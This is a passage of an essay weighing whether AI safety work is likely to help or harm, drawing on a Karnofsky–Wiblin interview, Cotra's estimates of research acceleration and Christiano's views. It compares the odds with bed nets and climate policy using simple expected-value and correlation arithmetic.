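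Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling overall progress would require. (Cotra is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment.) Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and researchers' time. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. With a slightly wider range of 2 to 3 times, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by roughly 4 to 9.

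The same model allows a rough check of Karnofsky's claim. Suppose safety-minded people do 10% of the research labour at AI companies, and they all leave without being replaced. Algorithmic progress falls to √0.9, or about 95%, of its former speed. Cotra's figures imply that better algorithms account for half to two-thirds of normal progress, so overall progress slows by about 3%. If they do 30% of the labour, it slows by 8 to 11%.

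So a slight slowdown is plausible if the people who leave are a small part of the workforce and no better than average. Founders and leading researchers may matter much more. The calculation also covers only the effect of people leaving now. If safety-minded founders started a race that would otherwise have begun years later, leaving now wouldn't undo that.

Forecasts about the speed of AI research have a poor record too. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

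None of this is good evidence against AI safety work as a whole. METR didn't measure how much safety-minded staff contributed to the faster pace. Bengio wants safety researchers to change employers, and Benton left Anthropic for METR, which also does safety work. If Bengio is right, working at AI companies may be a harmful part of AI safety, much as biofuel mandates may be a harmful part of climate policy. A faster pace is also a loss only if it takes away more time for safety work than AI-assisted safety research makes up for, or if that lost time matters more than getting new medicines and other benefits sooner.

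### The odds that a project helps

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone could be 60% confident that a well-defined AI safety project does good, or only 51%. Karnofsky thought anyone who feels confident of improving the next several billion years is mistaken. Wiblin replied that 51% might be right on that scale, but that over 20 to 50 years, he thought work on alignment, security and understanding how models function had about 60/40 odds of helping, if it had any effect.

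Karnofsky accepted 60/40 odds that effects of smaller scope would be positive, but said most people who go into AI safety hope for something much larger. He put their chance of doing good at "50+ε%", or barely above even, and expects the odds to look worse as people think of more considerations. He still considers AI safety probably the most important cause to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms cancels part of its advantage.

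Wiblin asked whether AI was more unpredictable than global health or animal welfare. Karnofsky said it was to some extent, because different groups in AI have opposite aims. But he thought the bigger problem was trying to count effects on everyone who will ever live, which would bring the odds that bed nets do more good than harm close to 50/50 too.

### Four possible differences

#### Groups with opposite aims

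Nobody campaigns for more malaria, but AI policy has opposing camps. Some people want a few closely supervised projects, because each additional one is another chance to lose control of a model. Others want many groups to have access to powerful AI, so that no single group can dominate. If the two camps want exactly opposite changes, at most one of them can be making things better. Someone who joins one camp, with no better judgment than the people in the other, therefore has at best about even odds of helping.

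Even technical work that sounds uncontroversial, such as making AI systems harder to sabotage, has some sign uncertainty. Wiblin mentioned a theory that the United States and China would race less if each feared that the other had sabotaged its AI. On that theory, better protection could make a race more likely. Karnofsky thought the fear might just as easily lead both countries to take the risk.

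People have opposing aims in AI policy, but also in the more contested parts of climate and animal work. Some governments fund research on solar geoengineering while others ban geoengineering activities. Conservationists reintroduce wolves, while some people who care about wild animals would like fewer predators. The immediate goals of health programmes don't divide people in this way, although even supporters of bed nets can disagree about whether a larger population is good.

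#### Benefits and harms from the same change

Some side effects are easy to avoid without losing the benefit. For example, GiveDirectly can avoid much of the resentment among neighbours by giving cash to every household in a village. Harms are harder to avoid when the change that causes them also produces the benefit.

Suppose a treaty reduces the number of advanced AI projects from ten to two. This lowers the chance of losing control of an AI system from 10% to 6%, but raises the chance that a small group uses AI to seize power from 3% to 6%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, r is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. If the chance of a power grab rises to 8% instead, r is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, and the treaty does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody has data that could rule out either case.

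Wiblin suggested preparing policies in both directions, so that a government could respond to whichever danger looked greater. Karnofsky objected that this isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power later or how they will use the option.

With some health and climate policies, as with the treaty, the same change can do both good and harm. Cleaner ship fuel, for example, saves lives and adds warming by removing the same particles. Scientists have the evidence to estimate both of these effects, even if they disagree about the figures, but they would have to guess the size of the treaty's effects.

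#### How widely people count the effects

People often judge bed nets by their effect on the children who sleep under them (a form of spotlighting) and AI safety by its effect on the whole future of humanity. This makes AI safety look more uncertain than it would if people judged both causes at the same scope. The table compares the causes at two scopes. The entry for the near-term effect of nets comes from the trials, and the other three come from the interview.

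| | People alive now, over a few decades | Everyone who will ever live |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | Very likely to help | Close to 50/50 |
| AI safety project | About 60/40, if it has any effect | Barely above 50/50 |

AI safety work and bed nets have similar odds of doing more good than harm if a donor counts the wider scope of effects, but bed nets do much better on the narrower scope. The scope is the donor's choice rather than a property of either cause. A donor who wants to call the two equal has to use the wider scope for both, and then has little reason to be confident in either.

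The wider scope also includes effects that people usually leave out of AI safety discussions, such as whether humanity's descendants would farm animals on other planets. For someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, even preventing human extinction might do harm.

#### Harm that nobody can undo

A catastrophe that killed everyone, or put one group permanently in charge, would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. A bed net programme is unlikely to cause such a catastrophe directly. Climate policy is a closer comparison, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and extinction is permanent. But most climate damage builds up over decades, which gives governments time to change their policies.

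Smaller decisions can also be hard to reverse. A researcher can't withdraw a technique once rival companies have copied it, and donors who helped to found a company can't undo its growth.

Irreversibility isn't evidence for either sign. If safety work might prevent a permanent catastrophe, failing to do it could be just as irreversible. If permanence makes every outcome ten times as important, the possible gains and losses both become ten times as large, so r stays the same. But permanent harm makes learning from mistakes much less useful, which is a reason to prefer projects that people can stop or reverse.

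### Whether many uncertain projects are safer than one

Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling every kind of AI safety work would have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would probably be better, because chance matters less in a larger sample.

Suppose each project has a 51% chance of gaining 1 and a 49% chance of losing 1. Its expected value is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and ten thousand such projects have a total expected value of 200. If n is the number of projects and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then

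standard deviation of the total ≈ √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If the projects are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 100. Zero is then two standard deviations below the expected total, so there is about a 98% chance that the projects do good overall. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,005. Assuming the total still roughly follows a bell curve, the chance that they do good overall falls to about 58%.

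If the effects of AI safety projects have a correlation of 0.01, even a million projects have about the same odds of doing good overall as 100 independent ones. Some correlation is very likely, because many projects share assumptions, such as that people should stay in control of AI or that slower progress is better. If one of these is wrong, thousands of projects could do harm together.

Buying more bed nets does little to reduce the risk of doing harm overall when nets are judged by their effects on all future generations. If a larger population turns out to be bad, nearly every net that adds to the population does harm for the same reason. AI safety projects are more varied, so their long-run effects should be less correlated.

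Karnofsky also suggested that some projects might be negatively correlated, which would make the total effect more predictable. However, if two projects exactly undo each other, their combined effect is always zero, so they can't both have a 51% chance of helping. Opposing projects reduce the risk partly because some of the effort spent on them is wasted.

Correlation doesn't change the expected value, which is 200 in both examples, so a donor who cares only about expected value can ignore correlation. The assumption that gains and harms are equally large on average matters more. If the average harm is more than about 4% larger than the average gain, a 51/49 project has negative expected value, and nobody can estimate either anywhere near that precisely.

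#### Projects that achieve nothing

Christiano thinks people worry too much about doing harm. For someone making a serious effort to do good, he thinks the bigger concern is that the work won't matter. Changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort, so he doubts that people often do it by accident. Wiblin agreed that most AI safety work will probably make no difference.

If q is the chance that a project has any effect, p is the chance that an effect is good, and gains and losses are equally large, then

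expected value = q × (2p − 1)

A project with a 10% chance of having an effect, and 60/40 odds that the effect is good, has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A project that is certain to have an effect, but with 51/49 odds that it is good, has the same expected value.

The two cases lead to different advice, though. With 60/40 odds of doing good rather than harm, raising the chance of having an effect from 10% to 20% adds 0.02 to the expected value, while improving the odds to 65/35 adds only 0.01. Christiano's advice fits this case. With 51/49 odds and a certain effect, moving to 52/48 doubles the expected value, so it is worth thinking much harder about possible harm.

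Christiano makes an exception for people who seek political influence or try to undermine other people's plans. Their work is more likely to have large effects, and others often push in the opposite direction. This exception covers a lot of AI safety work, including campaigns for new laws and efforts to slow particular companies.
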